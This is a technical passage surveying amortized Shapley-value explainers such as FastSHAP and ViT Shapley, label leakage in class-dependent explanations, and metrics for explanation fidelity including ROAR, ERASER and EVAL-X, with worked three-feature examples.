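| *c*, *a*, *b* | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| *c*, *b*, *a* | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.2 |

The averages sum to 0.4, which is the rise from 0.5 to 0.9. The control-flow feature *c* gives no information on its own but gets half of this rise, because it adds 0.4 in two of the orders and 0.2 in two others. The score for *b* is negative, even though the model's output doesn't depend on *b* when *c* = 1, because *b* = 0 is evidence against label 1 when *c* is unknown.

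Many orders share the same step, so the formula runs over subsets instead:

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{S\not\ni i}\binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big).$$

Here *d* is the number of features, *v*(*S*) is the profit when the features in *S* are known, and the sum covers every subset without feature *i*.

Shapley values are the only way of dividing the total that has four properties: (1) the scores sum to the total change, which is called efficiency; (2) features that contribute equally to every subset get equal scores; (3) a feature that never contributes gets zero; and (4) adding two profit functions adds their scores. By the second property, duplicate features get equal scores. If the three-bit input gains a fourth feature that always copies *a*, each copy gets 0.13, whereas both got zero when features were removed one at a time.

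The formula needs the profit of all 2<sup>*d*</sup> subsets, or about 10<sup>59</sup> for an image divided into 196 patches.

### Training without precomputed Shapley values

FastSHAP, like Kernel SHAP, relies on a second definition of the same values. Imagine predicting how far the output moves from its starting point when someone reveals a random subset of features, using only the sum of those features' scores. Among all scores with the correct total, the Shapley values make the smallest average squared error, provided that the subsets come from a distribution called the Shapley kernel:

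$$p(S)\propto\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}.$$

The kernel excludes the empty and full subsets, and it samples very small and very large ones most often. With 196 patches, it samples subsets of one patch 49 times as often as subsets of 98.

With three features, the six remaining subsets are equally likely. The Shapley values 0.3, −0.1 and 0.2 predict a change of 0.5 for *a* and *c* together, while the true change is 0.4. Their mean squared error over all six subsets is 0.020. CXPlain's importances for this input, scaled to sum to 0.4, are 0.2, 0 and 0.2, with a mean squared error of 0.027. No set of scores can bring the error to zero, because the change from *a* and *c* together is larger than the sum of their separate changes.

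Kernel SHAP solves this problem anew for every input. In FastSHAP, Jethani and colleagues put a network's output in place of the scores and average the error over inputs and classes as well:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y,S}\Big[\Big(v_{x,y}(S)-v_{x,y}(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i(x,y;\theta)\Big)^2\Big].$$

In each training step, the surrogate computes the two values of *v* for a random input, class and subset, and the training algorithm adjusts the explainer's weights θ to bring the sum of the subset's scores closer to the difference between them. Training doesn't require any true Shapley values. With enough data, a flexible enough network and perfect optimisation, the explainer would output the exact values.

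The scores must also add up to the correct total. FastSHAP computes the gap between the required total and the network's total, then spreads it evenly over the features. If the network outputs 0.35, 0.05 and 0.15 for the three-bit input, the total is 0.55 instead of 0.4, so each score falls by 0.05, to 0.30, 0.00 and 0.10. The distance from the true values shrinks from 0.17 to 0.14, although the score for *c* gets worse. Jethani and colleagues prove that the correction can never increase the overall distance. This is because it moves the scores to the closest ones with the right total, and the true values also have that total.

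Applying the correction during training improves accuracy more than applying it only afterwards. On census data, the average distance from the true values was 0.050 without the correction, 0.041 with it applied only to the finished network, and 0.023 with it also applied during training. Penalizing the gap instead generally made the estimates worse. Drawing more subsets per input and pairing each subset with its complement both improved accuracy.

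### Accuracy and speed

Jethani and colleagues tested FastSHAP on four tabular data sets with between 12 and 96 features. They ran Kernel SHAP until it converged to get reference values. On three of the data sets, the best competing sampler needed 200 to 500 model evaluations per input to match the accuracy of FastSHAP's single pass. That sampler averages over the orders in which features can be added, and pairs those orders to reduce noise. On the fourth, bank marketing data, they replaced the surrogate with marginal averaging and then with fixed values for missing features. The competing methods still needed at least 200 evaluations, so FastSHAP's advantage didn't depend on how it removed features.

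The reference values come from the same surrogate used to train the explainer, so these tests measure the explainer's error but not the surrogate's.

Exact Shapley values were infeasible to compute for images. The researchers divided each image into a 14 × 14 grid and used a separately trained evaluator, which accepts partly masked images, to check how often its prediction matched the classifier's original one. The exclusion score averages this agreement as the highest-ranked regions are removed, so lower is better. The inclusion score averages it as those regions are added, so higher is better. CIFAR-10 and Imagenette are photo datasets with ten classes each.

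| Method | Exclusion, CIFAR-10 | Inclusion, CIFAR-10 | Exclusion, Imagenette | Inclusion, Imagenette | Minutes per 1,000 Imagenette images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.04 |
| Kernel SHAP with surrogate | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 586 |
| Kernel SHAP with zeros | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 1,090 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| CXPlain | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.04 |

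FastSHAP has the best exclusion scores, and Kernel SHAP with a surrogate has the best inclusion scores. Both methods estimate the same Shapley values, so their scores would be almost equal if both were accurate. At least one must be quite inaccurate, but the experiment can't show which. FastSHAP also ran on these images without the correction that makes its Shapley estimates sum to the change in output, so they may not.

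FastSHAP took 146 minutes to train on Imagenette and 694 on CIFAR-10. It therefore saves time over Kernel SHAP with zeros after explaining about 135 Imagenette images or 1,530 CIFAR-10 images. It would save time over Grad-CAM only after more than half a million Imagenette images, so the reason to choose it over gradient maps has to be the quality of its explanations.

*Fast Shapley Value Estimation* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2023) simplified the training. Its explainer, SimSHAP, learns by ordinary squared error from quick estimates that are noisy but unbiased, and it needs no correction for the total. The paper shows that FastSHAP's loss amounts to the same regression with a different measure of distance. On three of the tabular data sets, SimSHAP was about as accurate as FastSHAP and trained faster, for example in 7.6 minutes instead of 16.2 on news data. On CIFAR-10 it took longer to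 train than FastSHAP, 324 minutes instead of 98. Its insertion score there, a measure similar to inclusion, was 0.757 against FastSHAP's 0.748, a negligible difference given standard deviations of about 0.1.

### Transformers and language models

Vision transformers process an image as a sequence of patches, so a patch is easy to remove by having the network ignore it. *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (Covert, Kim and Lee, 2022) used this to build ViT Shapley, a version of FastSHAP for images of 196 patches. Ignoring patches worked well in an unmodified classifier when fewer than a quarter were missing. Beyond that, its outputs drifted from the original prediction much faster than those of a surrogate fine-tuned on random masks.

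They also proved how the loss limits the explainer's error. If *L* is the explainer's loss and *L*\* the loss of the exact Shapley values, the average distance from the exact values is at most

$$\sqrt{2H_{d-1}(L-L^*)},\qquad H_{d-1}=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1{d-1}.$$

In the three-bit example, the scores 0.2, 0 and 0.2 have a loss 0.0067 above the minimum. This gives a bound of 0.14, exactly the scores' distance from the Shapley values. For 196 patches, the factor 2*H* is still only 11.7. But *L*\* is generally above zero and unknown, so a user can't turn a measured loss into a guaranteed accuracy.

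ViT Shapley was as accurate as Kernel SHAP run with roughly 120,000 model evaluations. It was also tested on deletion, a metric that works like exclusion but averages the class probability, so lower is better. On Imagenette, ViT Shapley scored 0.69, the best of ten other methods scored 0.78, and a random ranking scored 0.95. On X-rays of bones and joints, ViT Shapley scored 0.31 and the next best method 0.54. ViT Shapley was also much better at finding evidence for classes other than the true one. Most methods return nearly the same map for every class.

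Its main drawback is that it needs a second large network. *Gnothi Seauton* (2024) instead attaches a small side network to the frozen classifier. For a standard image classifier, this explainer has 2.4 million trainable parameters rather than 105 million, and it produces an explanation in 44% less time. Insertion and deletion scores stayed about the same. The side network uses the classifier's internal activations, so the method isn't black-box.

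Its explainer has 2.4 million trainable parameters instead of 105 million for a standard image classifier, and producing an explanation takes 44% less time. Insertion and deletion scores stayed about the same. The side network uses the classifier's internal activations, so the method requires access to the inside of the model.

Text has proved harder. Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, first showed how unstable the usual estimates are. They ran Kernel SHAP five times on the same restaurant reviews, with 200 samples and a different random seed each time. The rank correlation between two runs' word scores, averaged over all pairs, was 0.16, where 1 means identical rankings. With 8,000 samples it was 0.63. A slower sampler reached 0.84 but took about three minutes per review.

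Yang and colleagues used the slow sampler's scores to train an explainer by regression, a method that *Beyond Surface Alignment* also describes. The explainer takes less than 0.05 seconds per text. Its rankings had a correlation of 0.61 with the slow sampler's on reviews and 0.42 on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. For FastSHAP, adapted to text, the correlations were only 0.18 and 0.23. Yang and colleagues attribute this to memory limits, which allowed only 32 subsets per text. That is probably not the whole explanation, because FastSHAP did well on tabular data with 32 to 64 subsets per input.

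Work from 2025 and 2026 extends learned explainers to other kinds of data and other uses. The fast version of *GRAIL* explains time series about 1,000 times faster than the exact calculation, but becomes less faithful on synthetic data with a weak signal. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) uses one-pass explainers to compare definitions of a missing feature. It trains every explainer in the same way so that differences between sampling methods don't distort the comparison.

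A more basic difficulty is that Shapley's properties assume the same subset always has the same profit. *llmSHAP* (2025) points out that this assumption can fail for models that generate text, because they usually pick their words at random and so can give different answers to the same prompt. Measuring the probability of one fixed response, as AT2 does, avoids the randomness but still requires running the model on many subsets.

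### How an explanation can leak the label

FastSHAP returns a separate set of scores for each class, so someone has to choose which class to explain. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, call such methods, which also include LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM, class-dependent. A class-independent method, such as L2X, computes one explanation from the input alone.

The danger arises when the explained class is the true label. In the three-bit example, the input (1, 0, 1) has scores of 0.3, −0.1 and 0.2 for label 1, and the same scores with opposite signs for label 0. Suppose the explanation keeps the two features with the highest scores. When the label is 1, it keeps *a* and *c*, which give label 1 its correct probability of 0.9. When the label is 0, which happens one time in ten, it keeps *b* and *c* and omits *a*, the evidence against label 0. Given only *b* and *c*, label 0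 has a probability of 0.5, although the full input gives it 0.1.

The other seven inputs behave in the same way, so the average message needed to convey the label takes

$$0.9\log_2\frac{1}{0.9}+0.1\log_2\frac{1}{0.5}\approx 0.24\text{ bits.}$$

Encoding the label with all three features takes 0.47 bits, the minimum for any code that uses only those features. Two of the features cannot contain more information than all three. The extra information comes from the choice of features, which depended on the label. This is label leakage, and it occurs here with exact Shapley values and a perfect surrogate.

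Jethani and colleagues use a different construction to prove that leakage is possible. One feature, *x*<sub>1</sub>, is a random number between 0 and 1, and the other, *x*<sub>2</sub>, is always 0.5. The label is 1 with probability (*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>)/2. The explanation keeps *x*<sub>1</sub> when *x*<sub>1</sub> supports the true label and otherwise keeps *x*<sub>2</sub>, which is uninformative. If *x*<sub>1</sub> = 0.2, the full input gives label 1 a probability of 0.35 and label 0 a probability of 0.65. When the true label is 0, the explanation keeps *x*<sub>1</sub>, and label 0 still gets 0.65. When the true label is 1, it keeps *x*<sub>2</sub>, and label 1 gets 0.5 instead of 0.35. The true label's probability is never lower than with the full input, and it is often higher.

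They also give a hypothetical medical case in which a discharge summary implies a 55% chance that the patient will return to hospital. An explanation that drops "denies" from "denies chest pain" could make the chance look like 80%.

A complete set of Shapley values doesn't mislead in this way. The scores for label 0 sum to −0.4, which shows that the label's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The leak comes from keeping the highest scores and dropping the negative ones. Ranking by absolute value would prevent it with two classes, because the scores for one class are the negatives of the scores for the other, but with more classes the ranking can still depend on the class.

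### Why class-independent explanations cannot leak the label

Jethani and colleagues also prove that a class-independent explanation can't, on average, predict the label better than the full input does. The explainer computes its ranking from the input, and the ranking determines which features remain. By the data processing inequality, processing the input can't add information about the label. The kept features, even combined with the fact that the explainer selected them, therefore carry at most as much information about the label as the input does, and ignoring how they were selected can't improve the prediction.

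The theorem doesn't rule out encoding, which needs no access to the label. It also holds only on average, which matters for the most common use of class-dependent methods.

In practice the true label is usually unknown, so the user explains the predicted class. The prediction depends only on the input, so the explanation becomes class-independent and can't leak the true label on average. It can still make the predicted class look too likely for particular inputs. In the paper's example, *x*<sub>1</sub> is 1 with probability 0.8 and *x*<sub>2</sub> is 1 with probability 0.5. The first of three classes has probability 1 when *x*<sub>1</sub> = 1 and *x*<sub>2</sub> = 0, and 0.5 otherwise, so the model always predicts it. The explanation keeps *x*<sub>1</sub> when *x*<sub>1</sub> = 1 and *x*<sub>2</sub> otherwise.

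| *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub> | How often | Probability from the full input | Probability from the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 40% | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 1, 0 | 40% | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0, 1 | 10% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0, 0 | 10% | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The explanation overstates the prediction for half the inputs and understates it for another 40%. The understatements keep the average within the theorem's limit, but that doesn't help a user who has only one case to decide.

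### SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL

To avoid choosing a class, Jethani and colleagues change the profit. A subset is worth more the closer its output distribution comes to the distribution for the full input:

$$v_x(S)=-\mathrm{KL}\big(p(Y\mid x)\,\big\|\,p(Y\mid x_S)\big).$$

They use the term "distribution-aware" for methods that compare whole distributions in this way. SHAP-KL computes Shapley values for this profit separately for each input, and FastSHAP-KL trains a network with FastSHAP's loss.

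For the three-bit input (1, 0, 1), the new scores are 0.49 for *a*, −0.27 for *b* and 0.31 for *c*. They sum to 0.53 bits, the divergence when no features are known. *a* and *c* score highest whatever the label, so in the rare case of label 0, the explanation still gives that label its correct probability of 0.1. The drawback is that a positive score no longer shows which class a feature supports, only that the feature brings the reader closer to the model's output.

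The study compared ten methods on heart traces, retinal photographs and hospital discharge summaries. It added features to a surrogate's input in each method's ranked order, highest first, from none to all, and recorded the log-likelihood of the true label. When the seven class-dependent methods explained the true label, for many of them the log-likelihood was higher on all three data sets with some of the features than with all of them.

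An imperfect surrogate could produce the same pattern if it handles small subsets better than large ones. SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL give a rough idea of the surrogate's error, because in theory they can't beat the full input. But FastSHAP-KL slightly beat it on retinal images, as did SHAP-KL on discharge summaries. The class-dependent methods beat it by more, so Jethani and colleagues conclude that leakage is the main cause.

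The next table shows the average log-likelihood when class-dependent methods explain the predicted class instead. Values closer to zero are better. REAL-X is a distribution-aware selector that learns from a surrogate.

| Method | Heart traces | Retinal images | Discharge summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP-KL | −0.075 | −1.400 | −0.634 |
| FastSHAP | −0.088 | −1.851 | −0.627 |
| SHAP-KL | −0.073 | −1.596 | −0.618 |
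| Kernel SHAP with surrogate | −0.095 | −1.623 | −0.614 |
| REAL-X | −0.068 | −1.879 | training failed |
| Grad-CAM | −0.069 | −1.988 | not applicable |
| LIME | −0.095 | −1.594 | −0.614 |

The fairest comparisons are between FastSHAP-KL and FastSHAP, and between SHAP-KL and Kernel SHAP with a surrogate, because only the profit differs within each pair. The new profit helps on heart traces and retinal images but makes little difference on discharge summaries. On retinal images, FastSHAP-KL beats FastSHAP by a wide margin. On CIFAR-10, SHAP-KL scored −1.008 and its class-dependent counterpart −1.461.

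The retinal results need some caution, because guessing all five grades of disease with equal probability would score −1.61, better than several of the methods. The test set contains equal numbers of each grade, but the surrogate's predictions were probably skewed toward healthy eyes, which made up 73.5% of the original data.

Jethani and colleagues prove that, among methods without access to the true label, the best possible ranking by this measure is distribution-aware. But neither of their methods optimises the measure directly, and LIME matched or slightly beat SHAP-KL on two of the three data sets. They recommend distribution-aware methods over explaining the true label, but do not say whether these methods are better than explaining the predicted class.

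Training an explainer made the new profit practical for large collections. SHAP-KL took 6,348 minutes to explain 2,500 retinal images, while FastSHAP-KL took 2,918 minutes to train and then half a minute to explain them.

Class-dependent explanations are still useful when we ask about the same class for every input. For example, a chemist looking for new antibiotics may want to know which parts of each molecule make it more likely to stop bacteria growing. Because the class is fixed in advance, the choice of class can't reveal anything about a particular molecule.

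## How fidelity is measured

Which explainer wins a comparison often depends on the score. On photographs, FastSHAP beat Kernel SHAP on exclusion but lost to it on inclusion. In the 2026 comparison by Zheng and colleagues on brain recordings, whether TimeX++ or Dynamask ranked higher depended on what replaced the removed values. Rankings can reverse like this because the scores measure different things. Depending on the score, researchers compare an explanation with a known answer, blank out features and rerun the black box, train a new model on altered inputs, or ask people.

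### Comparing with a known answer

Synthetic data allow the most direct test, because the researchers write the rule that produces the labels and so know which features matter. If *R* is the set of relevant features for an input and *S* is the explainer's selection, the usual scores are

$$\text{share found}=\frac{|S\cap R|}{|R|},\qquad \text{share wrong}=\frac{|S\setminus R|}{|S|}.$$

Yoon reported these two percentages for INVASE. For methods that rank all features, Chen and colleagues used the median rank of the relevant ones.

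The planted features describe the data, but the black box may have learned a different rule. Chen and colleagues assumed that their networks had picked up the right features because the error rates were low. That assumption is reasonable for ten features and a simple formula, but less so when several features carry the same information.

An input can also have more than one correct explanation. In the three-bit example, the planted features for the input (1, 1, 1) are *a* and *c*. But when *a* and *b* are both 1, the output is 0.9 whatever *c* is, so keeping *a* and *b* is enough to determine the output. An explainer that keeps them still scores 50% found and 50% wrong.

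Schwenke and Atzmueller (2024), in *Saliency Methods are Encoders*, built data sets for which they could list every valid explanation. The labels come from small logic gates (AND, OR and XOR), and some inputs never affect the label. If two inputs of an OR gate are both positive, either one is a complete explanation. Each data set contains every possible input, from 256 to 65,536 in total, so a network with perfect accuracy must be using some valid line of reasoning. They check whether a method's scores fit any valid line of reasoning, using the irrelevant inputs as a baseline that relevant inputs should score above. They found that the order of the scores can itself reveal the class. Nobody can list all valid explanations for photographs or film reviews, so passing this test is a minimum requirement for a method and doesn't prove that it works elsewhere.

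Explainers that imitate a slow method can also be checked against that method's output. The distance or rank correlation between the two sets of scores measures how closely the network matches its target, but not whether the target is a good explanation. For the input (1, 0, 1), replacing hidden features with zeros instead of averaging over them changes the exact Shapley values from 0.3, −0.1 and 0.2 to 0.4, 0 and 0.4. An explainer that reproduces one set perfectly is therefore at a Euclidean distance of 0.24 from the other, about two-thirds of the length of the first set, taken as a vector.

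### Blanking out features and rerunning the black box

Real data rarely come with a known answer, so most scores rely on the black box. Post-hoc accuracy, which Chen and colleagues introduced with L2X, is the share of inputs for which the black box returns the same class when it receives only the selected features:

$$\Pr\big[\arg\max_y f_y(\tilde x_S)=\arg\max_y f_y(x)\big].$$

Here *f* is the black box and *x̃<sub>S</sub>* is the input with zeros in place of all unselected features. (The fidelity scores reported for VIBI have the same form but use its jointly trained predictor instead of the black box.)

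Suppose the explainer keeps *a* when *c* = 1 and *b* when *c* = 0. Its score is only 75%, even though the kept bit always equals the black box's prediction. When *c* = 0, the black box receives (0, *b*, 0) and always returns the right class. When *c* = 1, it receives (*a*, 0, 0). Because the last bit is zero, it outputs the second bit, which is also zero, so it predicts 0 even if *a* = 1. Agreement is therefore 100% in one half of cases and 50% in the other. If the explainer keeps *c* as well, agreement rises to 100%.

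If ones replace the missing bits, the selection without *c* scores 75% again, but the errors now fall on inputs with *c* = 0. An explainer that always keeps *a* scores 50% with zeros and 75% with ones. Choosing between *a* and *b* is therefore better than always keeping *a* when the filler is zeros, but only as good when it is ones. Averaging the black box's output over all values of the missing bits gives 0.7 when the kept bit is 1 and 0.3 when it is 0. The selection without *c* then scores 100%, the same as the selection with *c*. Post-hoc accuracy counts only the most likely class, so it ignores the difference between 0.7 and 0.9.

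Blanking part of an input can produce one unlike the training data, such as a mostly blank photograph. *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (Qin, Amariucai and colleagues, 2023) illustrates how such inputs affect a score, using a classifier of points in a plane. The horizontal position alone separates the two classes, but far from the data, the boundary between them is arbitrary. Setting the vertical position to zero moves one class across this part of the boundary, and accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. The vertical position then looks essential, although it isn't needed to tell the classes apart.

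#### Deletion, insertion and log-odds

Attributions rank all the features, so researchers can test them at every size of selection. A deletion curve records the probability of the class as the highest-ranked features disappear one after another. With *d* features, the score is the average height of the curve,

$$\frac{1}{d+1}\sum_{k=0}^{d} f_y\big(x\text{ without its top }k\text{ features}\big),$$

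and lower is better. An insertion curve starts from a blank input and adds features in the same order, so higher is better. Deletion tests whether the output depends on the top features, and insertion tests whether they are enough to produce it.

For the input (1, 0, 1) and the ranking *a*, *c*, *b*, deletion with zeros gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, an average of 0.3. No ranking can do better. With ones as the filler, the probability stays at 0.9 for every ranking, because *a* and *c* are already 1.

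Schwab and Karlen tested CXPlain by measuring how much the log-odds drop when features are removed. Log-odds magnify changes in probability near 0 and 1. A fall from 0.999 to 0.99 counts as 2.3 units, while a fall from 0.9 to 0.5 counts as only 2.2, so very confident predictions can dominate the average even when the removal barely changes their probabilities.

In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani and colleagues average an insertion curve drawn with a surrogate:

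$$\text{iAUC}=\mathbb{E}_{n}\,\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[\log p_{\text{surr}}\big(y\mid \text{top } n\% \text{ of the features of }x\big)\big],$$

with *n* uniform between 0 and 100. They point out a limit that applies to every such curve. Suppose two features together determine the label but say little separately, while a third feature alone almost determines it. The best single feature is the third, and the best pair is the other two. No ranking can put the third feature first and also leave it out of the top two. A good average over all sizes therefore doesn't guarantee that the ten words a user sees are the best ten.

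#### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

For text, the most common scores come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven data sets in which people have marked the passages that support each label. Let *ŷ* be the predicted class and *e* the explanation, meaning the words the explainer keeps. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the model's confidence when these words disappear, and sufficiency is the change when only they remain:

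$$\text{comp}=f_{\hat y}(x)-f_{\hat y}(x\setminus e),\qquad \text{suff}=f_{\hat y}(e)-f_{\hat y}(x).$$

DeYoung and colleagues define sufficiency with the opposite sign from the form above, in which higher is better for both scores. Comprehensiveness tests whether an explanation contains all the evidence the model used, and sufficiency tests whether it contains enough evidence for the prediction. Both scores have the same weakness as post-hoc accuracy, because the model receives fragments that no one would write.

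### Better scores from the same explanations

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) showed how much this weakness matters in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise it. They kept the classifier and the explanations unchanged, but wrapped the classifier with a second network that identifies the type of input. The wrapper passes complete reviews to the original classifier. If the input looks like an explanation for a class, the wrapper returns that class with confidence 1, and if it looks like a review with the explanation removed, the wrapper gives the class a confidence of 0.

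The table gives results for film reviews, where each explanation is the 10% of words with the highest scores. "Total" is comprehensiveness plus sufficiency. It can't exceed 1, because a model's confidence *c* in its prediction can fall by at most *c* and rise by at most 1 − *c*.

| Source of the explanation | Comprehensiveness | With wrapper | Total | With wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
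| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | −0.05 | 0.77 |

Random words with the wrapper beat every real method without it. The classifier's accuracy on complete reviews is the same in all rows.

The experiment shows that two models can behave identically on every real review, have the same explanations, and still get very different scores, because they behave differently on fragments. Ordinary training doesn't control that behaviour. The experiment doesn't show that published scores are inflated, since few developers would build such a wrapper. Comparing explainers on one fixed model is safer than comparing explained models with each other, but an explainer can still raise its score by choosing words whose removal produces an odd fragment.

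### Retraining on altered inputs

Another remedy is to train a new model on the altered inputs, so that they are no longer unfamiliar. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method for this called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". In each training and test image, ROAR replaces a chosen share of the pixels, taking the highest-ranked first, with the average colour. A new network is then trained from scratch on the altered training images and scored by its accuracy on the altered test images. The faster accuracy falls as the share grows, the better the ranking. ROAR therefore tests whether the top pixels held information that the remaining pixels don't provide.

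Hooker and colleagues showed why retraining is needed by removing pixels at random. On ImageNet, their network was 76.7% accurate on complete images. When they blanked out a random 90% of each image, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a network retrained on such images reached 63.5%. So most of the fall was not due to missing information. Some of the retrained network's advantage may come from learning to use pixels that the original network didn't use, but a deletion score is still hard to interpret if it can't separate missing information from other causes.

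They also built a data set of 16 features, only four of them informative, and removed features according to the worst possible ranking, which put the useless ones first. When they didn't retrain the model, accuracy fell quickly, which wrongly suggested that the ranking was good. When they did retrain it, accuracy didn't fall until all twelve useless features were gone.

The full test covered 18 methods and three image datasets, with each score averaged over five trained networks. With retraining, three basic gradient methods did no better than a random ranking and often did worse, although they had looked effective without it. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy gradient maps, did far better than random.

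#### What ROAR gets wrong

ROAR scores a new model rather than the one the user wants explained. Hooker and colleagues argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. If it doesn't fall, the pixels may have been useless, or other pixels may contain the same information. Duplicates can hide each other's importance, as they do in CXPlain. Hooker and colleagues therefore measure accuracy at several levels of removal, hoping that a sudden drop will show when the last copy is removed.

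ROAR may favour smooth maps because neighbouring pixels are usually nearly identical. When a map marks scattered pixels, removing them leaves their neighbours in place, while removing the pixels marked by a blurred version of the map takes out a whole patch. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) tested this on small colour photographs. Grad-CAM, which produces coarse maps, scored slightly better than the paper's own, more detailed method. After smoothing, the detailed maps did about as well as Grad-CAM's. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps in ROAR and in a later variant, ROAD. This bias may explain part of the original result, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that their two winning methods tended to remove whole objects while the others removed pixels all over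 the image.

A supplement to the ROAR paper tests the reverse procedure, KAR ("keep and retrain"), which keeps the top pixels and blanks out the rest. KAR hardly distinguished the methods because their accuracies were so close. This is not surprising, since a model retrained on a random tenth of the pixels reaches 63.5% accuracy. That figure is also a reason to ask for a random baseline whenever a paper reports high accuracy from a few selected features.

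#### Training a new classifier on extracts

FRESH, from *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, applies the keeping procedure to text. It was designed to build explainable classifiers, but the same steps can score an explainer. A first model is trained on full texts, and any method, such as attention or gradients, can be used to score how important each word is to that model. An extractor uses the highest scores to select a short extract from each text. A separate classifier is then trained on the extracts alone, and the explainer's score is that classifier's performance on extracts from new texts.

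Given 30% of each film review, the new classifier had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.94, compared with 0.95 for a model that reads the full text. Given 10% of each medical abstract, it scored 0.68, compared with 0.73. The gap was widest for single sentences from reviews, where it scored 0.81 with 20% of each sentence, compared with 0.90.

The paper calls such extracts faithful by construction because the classifier receives only that text. This guarantee covers only the new classifier, and the first model, which produced the importance scores, may work quite differently. The paper also acknowledges that the method can't explain why the extractor chose a particular extract.

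Later papers describe ROAR and FRESH differently from the original tests. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani and colleagues) presents ROAR as retraining on the selected features, which is KAR. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) presents FRESH as scoring the text that remains after removing the explanation, whereas the classifier in the original FRESH reads only the explanation. The difference matters because high accuracy is a good sign when the classifier reads the selected features but a bad sign when it reads what is left.

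#### The dilemma

Scoring with the original model requires giving it masked inputs, which it was not trained to handle. Retraining avoids this problem but creates another, because the new model trains on the explainer's own masks and can learn to infer the predictions from them. Suppose an explainer keeps *a* whenever the black box predicts 1 and *b* whenever it predicts 0. A new model can recover every prediction from the position of the kept bit, without using its value. Qin and colleagues found that VIBI's retrained predictor was 72% accurate on handwritten digits when given a single pixel from an irrelevant part of the image.

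Their own proposal keeps the original model but gives it complete images instead of blanked ones. One generative network reconstructs an image from the selected pixels and another from the remaining ones, with the gaps filled with values drawn from the data. If the selection is good, the black box assigns the right class to the first image but not to the second. The realistic filler makes the mask harder to detect. However, training also rewards both generators when the black box returns the right class, and this favors generators that use any trace of the class in the mask.

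### EVAL-X

EVAL-X, from *Have We Learned to Explain?*, is a surrogate used to score explanations. In each training step, a fair coin flip decides whether each feature stays visible or becomes a mask token, and the procedure adjusts the network *q* to give the true label a higher probability. The objective to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[\log q\big(y\mid m(x,r)\big)\big],\qquad r_i\sim\text{Bernoulli}(0.5),$$

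where *r* is the random mask and *m*(*x*, *r*) the masked input. After training, the network stays fixed. To score an explainer, researchers give it the selected features and record how well it predicts the labels.

At the optimum, *q* returns the correct probability of the label for every subset of features. The proof has three steps. First, with *d* features there are 2<sup>*d*</sup> masks, all equally likely, and the coin flips are independent of the input and the label. The objective is therefore a plain average over subsets *R*:

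$$\frac{1}{2^d}\sum_{R}\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[\log q(y\mid x_R)\big].$$

Second, the mask token lies outside the range of real values, so the network can always tell which subset it has received. A flexible enough network can behave like 2<sup>*d*</sup> separate models, one for each subset, and improving one term of the sum need not make another worse. Third, each term splits into two parts. If *F* is the true distribution,

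$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log q(y\mid x_R)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\log F(y\mid x_R)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(F(\cdot\mid x_R)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid x_R)\big)\big].$$

The network does not affect the first part. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when *q* equals *F*, so the best *q* is the true conditional distribution.

The first step depends on choosing the masks by coin flip. If the explainer chose them instead, the network could learn the same skewed probabilities as a jointly trained predictor, such as 0.9 instead of 0.7 in the three-bit example.

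Any distribution that gives every subset some chance has the same optimum as keeping each feature with probability one half, but the choice matters for a real network with limited training. An image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, and keeping each with probability one half leaves about 392, almost always between 350 and 434. An explanation with 50 pixels is unlike anything the network was trained on, so the problem of unfamiliar inputs partly returns. Jethani and colleagues concede that the optimum may be hard to reach, and Qin and colleagues expect this to be harder with many features.

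For data with 11 features, Jethani and colleagues could check the accuracy of EVAL-X by training a separate model for each of the 2,048 subsets. EVAL-X scored the selections slightly lower than the separate models did. They conclude that it preserves the order of the explainers, but on the first of their three data sets it reversed L2X and INVASE. EVAL-X gave L2X an AUROC of 0.742 and INVASE 0.740, while the separate models gave them 0.759 and 0.767. Small differences in EVAL-X scores are therefore not reliable, even with few features.

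EVAL-X also never runs the black box, so researchers have to train it on the black box's outputs to test an explanation of the black box rather than of the data.

### Seven scores for three selections

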